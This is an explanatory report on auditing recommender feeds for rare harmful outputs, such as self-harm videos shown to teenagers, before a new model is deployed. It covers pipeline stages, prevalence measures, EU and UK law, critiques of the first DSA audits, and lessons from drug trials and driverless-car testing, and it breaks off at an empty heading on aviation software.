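# Third-party auditing of recommender systems for rare harmful outputs before deployment

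## What a recommender audit examines and why rare harms escape it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually with models trained on past behaviour. Recommenders choose the next clip in a video app, the posts in a social feed and the products on a shop's front page. An audit checks what the recommender shows, and to whom, against criteria set in advance. In a pre-deployment audit, the auditor has to judge a new or changed system that the public has not yet used. The hardest harms to find are those that occur in a tiny fraction of recommendations.

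Much of the concern is about children. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram, which ended a trial over teen social media addiction and settled claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Addiction is about how long teenagers stay on a platform, and an audit of recommendations also has to examine what the feed shows them.

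A hypothetical short-video platform has 10 million users aged 13 to 17, each of whom sees 200 videos a day. Before releasing a new ranking model for these users, the platform wants to know how often the model would show a video that encourages self-harm. An impression is one item shown once to one user, so the platform delivers 2 billion impressions a day to this group. Even if only 1 impression in 100,000 is harmful, the group would receive 20,000 harmful impressions a day.

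### From upload to screen

Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, warn against speaking of "the" algorithm as if a platform had only one. A platform runs separate recommenders for its home page, search box and autoplay, and each chains several models together. These models usually retrieve candidate items, rank them, filter them and mix the remaining ones into a feed.

Suppose someone uploads a clip that encourages self-harm in coded words, and the automated scan meant to block illegal or offensive material before publication misses it. The platform knows little about how people respond to the clip (the cold start problem), so it first shows the clip to a small audience. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026), a simulation of such a platform, sets this first audience at roughly 200 to 500 impressions and widens distribution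 once the engagement rate passes 15%. Real thresholds will differ, but if engagement is the only test and the first few hundred viewers stay and watch, the harmful clip moves on to a larger audience.

When a teenager opens the app, retrieval cuts an enormous stock of videos down to a shortlist. YouTube's developers describe a shortlist of a few hundred candidates. X gathers about 1,700 posts, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who followed a post through the code that the company published in 2025. (X has since published newer code, which still retrieves, ranks and filters.) Some candidates come from accounts the user follows, and others are chosen by similarity, such as a shared topic or an overlap in who watched what. Similarity can put the coded clip on the shortlist of a teenager who doesn't follow the account that posted it, because a teenager who has lingered on sad videos resembles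 the people who watched the clip to the end.

Ranking then gives each candidate a score, in essence a weighted sum of predicted reactions:

$$s(u,v) = m\sum_k w_k\,p_k(u,v)$$

Here $p_k(u,v)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ reacts to item $v$ in way $k$ (a like, a reply, a repost), $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives to that reaction, and $m$ stands for later adjustments. X's default model predicts 15 such probabilities. Under the code's default settings, a reply from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. The score accounts for harm only if the platform includes it, for instance as a predicted complaint or as a penalty.

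The platform in the example wants to replace its ranking model, and a new model can cause harm even if nobody uploads anything new. The coded clip may have ranked 900th in thousands of shortlists, where nobody saw it, and the new model's scores can move it up to 5th.

On X, filters run before and after ranking. They drop posts that are more than 48 hours old, that the viewer has already seen, or that carry an unsafe label. This filtering is the last barrier meant for harmful material, and it depends on accurate labels. Four of the filters, when X switches them on, use labels from Grok, the company's language model, and let through any post that Grok fails to label.

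The last step mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and other modules. X has about twenty of these, including a video carousel that draws on a separate product. In the short-video system described in *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025), the final reordering happens on the user's device. An auditor who checks only the ranked list therefore hasn't fully checked what users see.

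Some companies are now merging these stages. Generative recommenders produce item codes much as a language model produces words, and *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) notes that they mostly serve as the retrieval stage. But OneRec, from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, can replace both retrieval and ranking. *TGR* (2026) reports that Tencent has the same goal for part of its work on feeds. When one model produces the final list, the auditor has no intermediate shortlist to inspect and so can't see whether a harmful item was ever a candidate.

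### Three kinds of harmful output

A harmful output is an impression, or a sequence of impressions, that meets a written definition of harm fixed before testing. The simplest definition is that the item shown is prohibited. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta removes content that encourages suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. A trained reviewer can usually apply such a rule by looking at the item alone. In the running example, a video that encourages self-harm is harmful no matter who sees it.

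Meta's rules also allow people to discuss these subjects to raise awareness or seek support. A survivor's video about recovery is lawful and helps many viewers, but it may harm a 14-year-old in crisis who sees it in their feed. To judge whether a lawful item is harmful, the reviewer needs to know something about the person it is shown to, so the test has to record what kind of user each account represents.

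A harmful sequence is harder still, since each item may be acceptable for that user on its own. Revealing Reality (2025), a British research agency, surveyed children about what they had seen in the past week. Of those who had seen people talking about their experiences of self-harm, 12% had seen such content ten or more times on at least one platform. The figure was 20% for dieting or restrictive food choices. A reviewer who judges each video separately would pass most of this material. The definition has to specify a time window and a number of items, and the auditor has to keep the impressions in order.

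These definitions cover only exposure. Meßmer and Degeling point out that the spread of content on a platform does not show that it affects anyone's mental health, and that establishing such an effect requires separate research.

Shops and app stores raise the same questions. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes Taobao's shopping feed, which also runs through recall (retrieval), ranking and re-ranking. A harmful output there might be a banned product, a lawful slimming pill shown to a child with an eating disorder, or a long run of loan offers shown to someone in debt. Taobao has also had a method in production for over six months that returns items to the feed if the ranking model scored them but the user never saw them. This is harmless for most goods, but it means that a change in the pipeline can show users, for the first time, items that earlier rankings had kept out of sight.

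### Counting harm by impression and by account

Prevalence is the share of impressions that are harmful. Meta's *Prevalence*, a page last updated in March 2025, explains how the company estimates it. Reviewers label a sample of views, and Meta uses the labels to estimate what share of all views went to violating content. It counts views rather than posts because one violating post may reach a million people or nobody. For the rarest violations, the sample contains too few cases for a precise estimate, so Meta gives only an upper limit, such as no more than 4 views in 10,000.

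*7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a paper by the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argues that reporting harmful views as a share of a huge total can mask a great deal of harm. It also cites testimony to the US Congress by Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, on the gap between Meta's narrow definition of harm and what people report experiencing. A wider definition would answer Béjar's complaint but not the one about the denominator. To address that, the auditor also needs to measure the share of accounts that receive at least one harmful impression in a given period.

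If every impression has the same independent chance $p$ of being harmful, an account that sees $n$ impressions meets at least one harmful one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 in 100,000 and each account sees 1,400 videos a week, about 1.4% of accounts see a harmful video that week. But harmful impressions are seldom spread so evenly. The table holds the total in the running example at 20,000 harmful impressions a day and varies only the number of accounts that receive them.

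| Accounts at risk | Harmful rate in their feeds | Accounts reached in a week | Accounts reached ten or more times in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | about 139,000 (1.4%) | none |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 75,000 (0.75%) | none expected |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 (0.01%) | 1,000 |

Prevalence per impression is the same in all three rows. Prevalence per account falls as the harm concentrates in fewer accounts, even though in the bottom row a thousand teenagers each see about 140 such videos a week. A platform that reported only these two measures could make its worst case look like its best. Counting the accounts with repeated exposure would reveal the concentration.

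Survey evidence suggests that real exposure is uneven. In Revealing Reality's *Suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorders*, 18% of children with low wellbeing reported seeing content that encourages or promotes self-harm, compared with 3% of those with high wellbeing. Part of that gap may come from what unhappy children search for, or notice and remember. An audit that tests average accounts will still mostly miss the accounts at risk.

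A company can report a tiny prevalence figure and a charity an alarming exposure figure without contradicting each other. A survey of 1,825 children by the Molly Rose Foundation (2026), a British suicide-prevention charity, found that 34% had seen high-risk suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content on major platforms in the past week. If each child saw 1,400 items a week, as in the running example, and the harm were spread evenly, a rate of only about 0.03% of impressions would be enough to reach a third of them. With uneven spread, the rate would have to be higher. No one can convert one figure into the other with confidence, though, because the survey relies on memory, covers several platforms and defines harm more broadly than one company's rules do.

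Platforms can also survey their users. Meta asked a random sample of Instagram users about 22 kinds of bad experience, partly because its other measure covered only policy violations, according to an internal description of the survey that the Molly Rose Foundation gave to the UK regulator Ofcom.

### Who audits, and before what

Meßmer and Degeling sort audits by the auditor's relation to the platform. The platform's own staff carry out first-party audits. Outside firms that the platform hires and gives access carry out second-party audits. Third-party auditors have no contract with the platform. By this definition, the independent audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of the largest platforms are second-party, since the platform commissions and pays for them. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that conducts uncontracted audits itself, argues that paid auditors, like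 financial auditors, have a motive to please clients to keep lucrative contracts, and that they may lend respectability to weak methods they devised themselves.

The objection is fair, but defining third-party auditors by the absence of a contract works poorly for tests before release. Outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if the platform or a public authority lets them in, and that access nearly always comes with an agreement. A third-party auditor is better defined as an examiner who neither built nor operates the system and who reports against stated criteria. Who chose the auditor and who pays are then evidence about the auditor's independence.

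"Before deployment" also needs defining when the feed is already live and changes every week. It can mean before a new product launches, such as the short-video section that YouTube added beside its main recommendations, or before a new model goes into an existing product. *UNIQUE* (2026) describes such a model, which has handled retrieval for every online request in a home feed, a discovery page and a short-video feed since January 2026. Users of those feeds would have seen no launch. The ranking model in the running example is also a change to an existing product.

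A new objective also counts, even when the code change is trivial. After Facebook added emoji reactions in 2016, it began to weigh them five times as heavily as a like. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content. According to Meßmer and Degeling, users received less problematic content after Facebook reversed it. Finally, a platform may extend an existing feed to a new group of users, for example from adults to 13-year-olds, without changing the model. Even if the items and scores stayed the same, the harm rate would change, because what counts as harmful depends on who is watching.

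No outside auditor can examine every weekly adjustment, so someone has to decide which changes are large enough to test. EU law ties its duty to functions likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. The Facebook case suggests that the number of lines of code changed is a poor guide to that impact.

Rarity, change and limited access make recommender audits difficult. Ordinary testing usually misses rare harms. If reviewers look at 10,000 recommendations from the new model and the true rate of harmful ones is 1 in 100,000, they should expect to find 0.1 harmful recommendations, and about nine such tests in ten will find none. Reviewers who find none therefore cannot tell whether the model causes 20,000 harmful impressions a day or zero.

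Changes to the system and its content undermine even a test that was large enough. X sets many of its recommender's values while the system runs, and they can differ between groups of users in an experiment, so there may be no single version to audit. New uploads also keep arriving.

An auditor's access limits what they can examine. An outsider can use a test account, which imitates a user, to see what a live feed recommends to that account, but cannot see the labels, the weights or what other people receive. An unreleased model has no public feed, so the auditor depends on the company being audited to produce the recommendations.

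## What the law requires before and after launch, and what audits have checked

EU and British law both make platforms assess some changes before launch, but neither makes them wait for an outsider to check that assessment.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The main EU law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022). Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If the short-video platform in the running example is that large, three articles of the DSA matter most for its new ranking model.

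Article 34 requires the platform to identify and assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its design, its algorithms and the way people use it. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to children's rights, elections, public health and users' mental well-being. A feed that shows self-harm videos to teenagers clearly poses such a risk. The platform must weigh how likely and severe each risk is, and whether the recommender's design influences it. It must do this every year and before it deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks.

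The DSA defines neither "functionality" nor "critical impact". The relevant article lists recommender design first among the factors to consider, so it would be hard to argue that a new ranking model is not a functionality just because users see no new button or page. Still, the company makes the first decision. If it decides that the model is not critical, it can wait until its next yearly assessment. Otherwise, it must write the assessment before launch, keep the supporting documents for three years and give them to a regulator on request, but it does not need anyone's approval to launch.

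In the Council of the EU's text of the law, Article 35 requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to mitigate the risks they have found. It lists testing and adapting the recommender as a possible measure, but does not require any particular test.

Article 37 requires the platform to undergo an independent audit of its compliance with the DSA, including Articles 34 and 35, at least once a year and at its own expense. The audit covers a period that has already passed. Suppose the new ranking model goes live on the first day of an audit year with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, and the auditor reports a year later. By then the model will have delivered 7.3 million harmful impressions to teenagers.

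Publication takes longer still. According to the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* (2024), the Commission designated the first very large platforms on 25 April 2023 and expected them to publish their risk assessments by the end of November 2024. The assessments had been due four months after designation, so the public waited about 15 months to read them, during which a feed that changes every week would have changed about 65 times.

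The DSA allows a platform to schedule an audit before a major launch but doesn't require it. Platforms must be audited at least once a year, and the Commission has acknowledged that more frequent audits may sometimes be necessary.

### How an auditor reaches an opinion

The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Before choosing any methods, the auditor must estimate the audit risk, the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion about whether the platform complied. This risk has three parts. Inherent risk comes from the service and the people who use it, and would be high for a personalised video feed popular with teenagers. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks fail to catch an error, for example if its self-harm classifier doesn't detect coded words and its harm figures come out too low. Detection risk is the chance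 that the auditor also misses the error. The auditor can reduce only detection risk, so a risky service with weak checks needs more thorough testing.

The auditor must reach "reasonable assurance", which the Regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence, without giving a percentage. One auditor might examine 10,000 recommendations and another 10 million, and both might claim reasonable assurance, although at a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 the first would usually find nothing. The Regulation limits this discretion somewhat by requiring the auditor to justify the sample size in the report, choose it without interference from the platform, and take account of personalisation and of groups such as minors. The auditor must also state a materiality threshold, the point at which deviations or errors would affect the conclusion. This threshold may be a number, which gives auditors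 a legal basis for testing the ranking model against a numerical limit on harm.

The law is less clear on whether the auditor must test the recommender. The binding articles always require the auditor to examine the platform's internal controls and analyze its compliance, including that of its algorithms. They require direct tests of an algorithm only if the auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance or considers tests necessary. But in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Commission says that methods for auditing algorithms "should include tests". Its examples include simulated environments, data scraping and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail). Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. An auditor who has no reasonable doubts about compliance and sees no need for tests can therefore probably comply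 without testing the recommender.

An auditor who wants to run it has strong rights on paper. The platform must give the auditor access to data, staff, premises and testing environments without undue delay. The definition of a misstatement covers omissions and errors in the testing environment, so a platform that supplied a cleaner version of its feed for the audit would be making a misstatement.

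For each obligation the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- "Positive" means that the platform complied.
- "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the platform's benchmarks or recommends improvements that would not change the conclusion.
- "Negative" means that it did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the auditor's overall opinion on the platform's legal obligations negative. If the auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance either way, the report must explain why. If the opinion is not positive, the platform has a month to set out what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. It may decline to follow them if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken.

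The Regulation also requires auditors to examine how the platform decided which new functionalities were critical, and whether it identified them correctly and carried out the assessments properly. This is the closest the EU system comes to an outside check on a launch. The auditor of the short-video platform could conclude that the company should have assessed its ranking model before release, but would normally report this months after teenagers had started using it.

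### The UK's duty to assess changes

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services of any size on which users share content. Before a provider makes a significant change to any aspect of its service's design or operation, it must assess how the change would affect the risk from illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, the provider must do the same for content that is harmful to them. "Significant" seems easier to meet than the DSA's "critical", and "any aspect" makes it hard to argue that a ranking model doesn't count. Unlike the DSA, the Act doesn't require a yearly audit, although the regulator, Ofcom, can require a report from a skilled person.

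Ofcom has also addressed on-platform testing, in which a company gives a new version of its recommender to some users and compares them with the rest. Its code on illegal content, in force since March 2025, recommends that riskier services collect safety metrics during these tests. Staff can then see whether the new version exposes users to more illegal content before they decide whether to adopt it. Companies already run these tests to measure engagement, so the extra cost should be modest. But a metric for illegal content would not count lawful videos that do harm through repetition.

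On-platform tests also expose real people to harm. If the short-video platform tried its new model on 1% of its teenage users, 100,000 teenagers would see a total of 20 million videos a day. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 200 of those views would be harmful. In March 2026 Ofcom demanded that platforms stop testing products on children. A company probably could not follow that demand and still measure the effect of a new children's feed by testing it on them.

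Withholding a change can also be dangerous. In August 2026, US senators demanded answers from TikTok about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to an internal TikTok review obtained by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The changes might not have saved him, but an experiment on a safety feature leaves some users without it, so an assessment made before the experiment has to consider both groups.

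### What the first audits checked

At the end of 2024, 19 providers published the first audit reports under the DSA. Large accounting firms did most of the audits. Ernst & Young audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X hired a consultancy, FTI Consulting. The legal scholar Holznagel read most of the reports and, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found them "in many ways, not very ambitious".

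The largest gaps were in the duties that matter most for harmful recommendations. EY reached no conclusion on whether Facebook had complied with the core of Articles 34 and 35, and KPMG reached none for TikTok. EY said it could not gather enough evidence to form an opinion because the Commission was investigating the platform and might hold contrary evidence. Holznagel finds no basis for this in the DSA, and notes that EY itself said Meta had cooperated fully. FTI audited X's compliance with Articles 34 and 35 even though the Commission had opened proceedings on them there too. It reported that it had seen no evidence that X had conducted its risk assessments "in a robust and effective way".

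EY examined YouTube's risk assessment mainly as a procedure. It inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the reasons given for the probability and severity of each risk. Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned the criteria or formed its own view of the risks, and the wording suggested to him that it had not. EY also stated that it expressed no opinion or assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", so its report cannot be used as evidence of what YouTube's recommender shows to a vulnerable teenager. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements.

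Auditors looked more closely at Articles 27 and 38, which concern transparency and choice. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, and to make any options for changing them easy to reach. Under Article 38, very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, compared the audits of these articles for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, and found that methods varied widely:

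| Platform | How the auditor checked the recommender options |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Inspected the recommender's outputs before and after a change of options |
| Pinterest | Examined model documentation and code for the effect of opting out of profiling |
| Snapchat | Took a sample of recommenders and checked that the company had tested and approved them under its own policies |
| Facebook | Apparently worked from documents: the public description of the system and sample changes |
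| X | Could not carry out the planned substantive testing, for lack of audit resources |

Chapman considers the YouTube check the most robust, while Holznagel sees the same audit as giving up on assessing algorithms. Both can be right, because comparing outputs can show that a control works without showing whether the feed is safe. In the running example, an auditor could confirm that turning off profiling changes a 14-year-old's recommendations and still not know whether either feed contained self-harm videos. X's audit was more critical than the others but lacked the tests needed to show how the recommender behaved.

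Even the check on user choice could overlook the purpose of the rule. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's and Instagram's option without profiling did not stay switched on, but EY did not flag this as a problem. EY used the wording of the law as its criterion, supplemented where possible by Meta's own definitions, and had not determined whether a choice that keeps resetting is effective.

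*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces these weaknesses to the auditors' methods. It examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, covering recommender transparency and choice, the ban on profiling-based advertising to minors, and limits on the use of sensitive data in advertising. It finds inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors had followed ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work other than financial audits. Under it, an auditor inspects documents and code samples, watches staff carry out a procedure, interviews managers, seeks confirmation from third parties, and repeats some procedures independently. These techniques can establish that a control exists and works on the day of the visit. That is good evidence about a payment approval system, which tends to work the same way the next day, but weaker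 evidence about a recommender, which responds to each user and keeps changing.

Documents can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research in which TikTok told test accounts that it had recommended videos because "You commented on similar videos". This explanation appeared on 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who compared it with TikTok's published description might have found a match. Solarova and colleagues therefore want auditors to simulate users and record what the recommender shows them. Their paper does not examine audits of compliance with Articles 34 and 35, so it only indirectly supports using this method to audit for harmful content.

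All three reviews rely on what the auditors published, and the auditors may have done more than they described. Holznagel complains that the descriptions of tests are too abstract to show which interfaces or dummy users, if any, an auditor tried. The reviews also cover only the first round of audits. More yearly audits have come due since then, so the failings of 2024 are weak evidence of how auditors work in late 2026.

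### The auditors' side

The auditors had some good excuses, the first being a lack of time. For platforms designated in April 2023, the first audited period began about four months later, and the auditor then had a year to complete the report. The Commission adopted the detailed audit rules in October 2023 but did not publish the final text until 2 February 2024, about five months into the audited year. The auditors also had no earlier reports to compare against.

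The law was also vague. Platforms have to use "plain and intelligible language" and disclose the "most significant" criteria in their recommenders, but the DSA defines neither phrase. EY noted in its Facebook audit that many obligations needed the company's own legal determinations, benchmarks or definitions. TikTok took "main parameters" to mean broad categories of signals, Snap took them to mean the primary factors that determine the output, and YouTube and X gave no definition. Articles 34 and 35 are even vaguer, since an auditor has to decide whether a risk assessment was "diligent" and a safeguard "effective" without any official figure for how much harm is too much.

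EY went further and agreed in its contract with Meta to give no opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel objects that an auditor who adopts the company's interpretation only checks whether the company followed its own reading of the law. He is right about the danger, but it comes partly from the European Commission's rules, which require auditors to base their criteria on benchmarks the platform supplies. If an auditor finds that the platform meets those benchmarks but has remarks on them, the recitals recommend the verdict "positive with comments". An accounting firm could reasonably read these rules cautiously.

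Stricter definitions would help, but Solarova and colleagues warn that too much standardisation could produce rigid rules that do not suit different platforms or keep up with changing algorithms. Vague definitions are less of an excuse for not testing than for not reaching legal conclusions. An auditor can record how often a test account for a 14-year-old receives self-harm videos without first settling what "effective" means.

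### Three enforcement cases

The Commission first tested the duty to assess risks before launch on a feature that was easy to identify, the reward programme in TikTok Lite. TikTok released the app in France and Spain in April 2024. It gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and users could exchange the points for vouchers. According to the Commission, TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing its risks, including addiction among children. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme, and TikTok suspended it two days later. In August TikTok committed to withdrawing the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made the commitment binding. The case ended without a ruling that TikTok had broken the law.

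The Commission could act within weeks because it only had to ask for an assessment that should have been written before launch, and did not have to measure any harm. A company that had written a poor assessment would have been harder to stop.

X's case is closer to the running example because it concerns a change to the recommender in an existing product. In January 2026, the Commission extended its 2023 inquiry into X to cover the company's announced switch to a recommender based on Grok. The Commission set out to examine whether X had properly assessed and mitigated the risks of its recommenders, including the effects of the switch. Opening an inquiry is not a finding that X broke the law. A decision could help other companies by clarifying whether they must assess the risks before replacing the model behind an existing feed.

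The third case concerns TikTok's "For You" feed, which had been running for years when the Commission announced a preliminary finding on 6 November 2026 that it breaches the DSA. This is a formal accusation, and TikTok can examine the evidence and respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The complaint is about "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches one kind of video receives more and more of the same. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* gives videos about sadness, isolation and body image as examples. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor took effective measures against it.

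Officials said they had deliberately left out videos that were illegal or against TikTok's rules, so the case is about harmful sequences of videos. The investigators studied about 20,000 videos and internal company records, and consulted specialists in mental health and in system design. Martin reports that one official said the team had not needed access to the exact algorithm.

That is encouraging for auditors with limited access, but it does not apply to every harm. If 1 in 100,000 recommendations is harmful, a random sample of 20,000 will contain only 0.2 harmful ones on average. The Commission, by contrast, was looking for a pattern it believes is common in certain users' feeds. It also had a live service to observe, and it spent two and a half years building its investigative tools. Officials are keeping the specific test methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also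 prevents outside researchers from checking them.

TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they misrepresent its architecture and its commitment to safety, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The company says it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. It offers a "not interested" button, a way to refresh the feed and "dispersion", a technique for spreading out similar videos. The Commission's preliminary view is that the button stops working after a while, refreshing helps only briefly, and dispersion is ineffective.

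TikTok's risk report offers little evidence on whether dispersion works. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that dispersion applies to videos TikTok allows, but the company supports its rating of the remaining risk with figures on videos it removed. Those figures can't show whether a teenager still receives a fifth permitted video on the same theme. The report also doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates, so an auditor would have no stated limit to test against. These gaps don't prove that dispersion fails. TikTok may have better evidence in its internal data, which it could present in its formal reply.

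KPMG had left these same duties out of its first audit of TikTok because the Commission was investigating. The Commission's preliminary finding came almost two years after that audit was published. If other auditors follow KPMG's reasoning, a platform under investigation may have no published outside verdict on its recommender until the investigation ends.

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they like, make its controls easier to use and test its algorithm regularly. It also wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to choose videos, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. In September 2026 the Commission had already proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. If it passes, an auditor could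 check part of a children's feed before launch by examining which signals the ranking model uses. But a model that met the rule could still recommend self-harm videos to a teenager who had asked for videos about sadness.

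## Which methods carry over from medicines, transport, banking and accounting

Drug makers, car makers, banks and accountants must all check products or figures before other people rely on them. EU law already bases its platform audits on accounting methods, and many proposals for stricter rules use methods from medicines. Each method depends on conditions in its own industry, such as products that stay the same after testing or unmistakable failures, and recommenders meet only some of these conditions.

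### Medicines

A drug company tests a new medicine on a few dozen people, then on hundreds and often on thousands, and can stop if a phase goes badly. Regulators and drug companies in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed in the ICH E1 guideline (European Medicines Agency, *Population Exposure*, 1995) that about 1,500 people should take a drug before approval if it is for long-term treatment of a condition that isn't life-threatening. Usually 300 to 600 of them should take it for six months, and at least 100 for a year.

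Trials of this size suit common harms. If none of the 100 patients has a serious reaction within the year, the company can be reasonably sure that the true yearly rate is no higher than 3%. Under the guideline, trials are not expected to characterise reactions that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. If a reaction affects 1 in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that none of the 1,500 patients will have it. Regulators accept that trials can miss rare reactions because they monitor drugs after approval, and because patients get a treatment in return for the risk.

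Suppose the short-video platform ran a trial of the same size, with 1,500 teenage accounts for a week. The accounts would receive 2.1 million videos. If 1 in 100,000 videos were harmful and the harm were evenly spread, about 21 of them would be harmful, enough to detect the problem. But if all the harm fell on 1,000 of the 10 million accounts (1 in 10,000), the trial would again have an 86% chance of including none of the affected accounts.

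Phased clinical trials also rely on a fixed product and willing volunteers. The tablet on sale is chemically the same as the one in the trial, whereas a platform may retrain its ranking model within days. Patients agree to take part in a trial, and doctors monitor them. A 13-year-old who opens an app has not agreed to take part in a test, so the trial phases are a poor model for testing a children's feed. Test accounts avoid the consent problem because no child sees the recommendations.

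ICH E1's exceptions are more useful here than its standard numbers. It calls for more patients when similar drugs have caused a specific serious harm, when the benefit is small or uncertain, or when the drug may add to a harm that is already common. The new ranking model arguably meets all three conditions. Earlier feeds have recommended self-harm videos, a slightly better order of clips does little for a teenager, and the existing model probably already shows some of these videos. An auditor who borrows from ICH E1 should therefore consider 1,500 accounts too few.

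Drug trials also compare a new treatment with a placebo or an existing drug. Auditors can compare ranking models more directly, because they can send the same request from the same test account to both the old and new models, whereas a patient can't take two drugs at once and experience their effects separately. The comparison shows whether the new model is worse than the old one, but not whether the old one was acceptable.

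### Self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to be driven to test their safety by counting crashes. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

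That figure assumes no deaths. To estimate a fatality rate to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take about 11 billion miles. Injury rates are easier to test because injuries are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months, would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

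Recommendations are much easier to produce than miles of test driving. The teenagers in the running example watch 275 million videos in a little over three hours, and a server can generate as many recommendations without showing them to anybody. Deciding which ones are harmful takes much more work. A fatal crash is unmistakable, but a reviewer has to watch a video and apply a definition of harm to it. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to judge about 300,000 recommendations and find none harmful, which would take 2,500 hours at 30 seconds each.

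Because test-driving alone could not establish whether driverless cars were safe, Kalra and Paddock called for simulations, tests of particular scenarios, pilot studies and rules that regulators could revise as they learned more. Governments have since moved in this direction, and on 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must support their claims with simulations, track tests and real-world trials, and must show that their virtual test tools are credible, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also keep monitoring the cars after release.

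The rules centre on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that the manufacturer identifies hazards, shows how it has reduced them and argues that the remaining risk is low enough. Authorities can audit the company, ask for demonstrations or demand more tests. The draft contained no numerical performance limits. The drafters relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, which reproduces records of the negotiations.

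A platform could write a safety case for a ranking model. For example, the platform might claim that the model rarely recommends self-harm videos to teenagers, and support the claim with results from test accounts, measurements of its filters and an explanation of what happens when a filter fails. This method is weak because the platform writes the argument and chooses the evidence. Without a numerical limit, an auditor and the platform could also disagree about whether a given harm rate is unreasonable.

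Scenario tests work for cars because engineers know many of the situations that cause crashes and can reproduce them, for instance by sending a dummy pedestrian into the road. Some harmful situations on a feed are also predictable, such as a teenager who keeps watching sad videos. However, each video depends on how the teenager reacted to the last one, so the test account has to behave like a real teenager over hundreds of videos. If it skips every sad video, the auditor may never see the feed that a distressed teenager would get.

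Car makers must describe the conditions in which an automated driving system may operate, including the roads, speeds, weather and lighting. A platform could do the same for ages, languages, countries and parts of the app. If its tests covered only English-speaking users aged 13 to 17, it would need new evidence before using the model for 11-year-olds or in Polish. The two cases differ when conditions change without warning. A car can stop when it starts to snow, but a feed keeps running when people invent a new code word for self-harm. The nearest equivalent to stopping is to switch back to an older feed that the auditor has already tested, though that feed may also miss the new code word.

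### Aviation software

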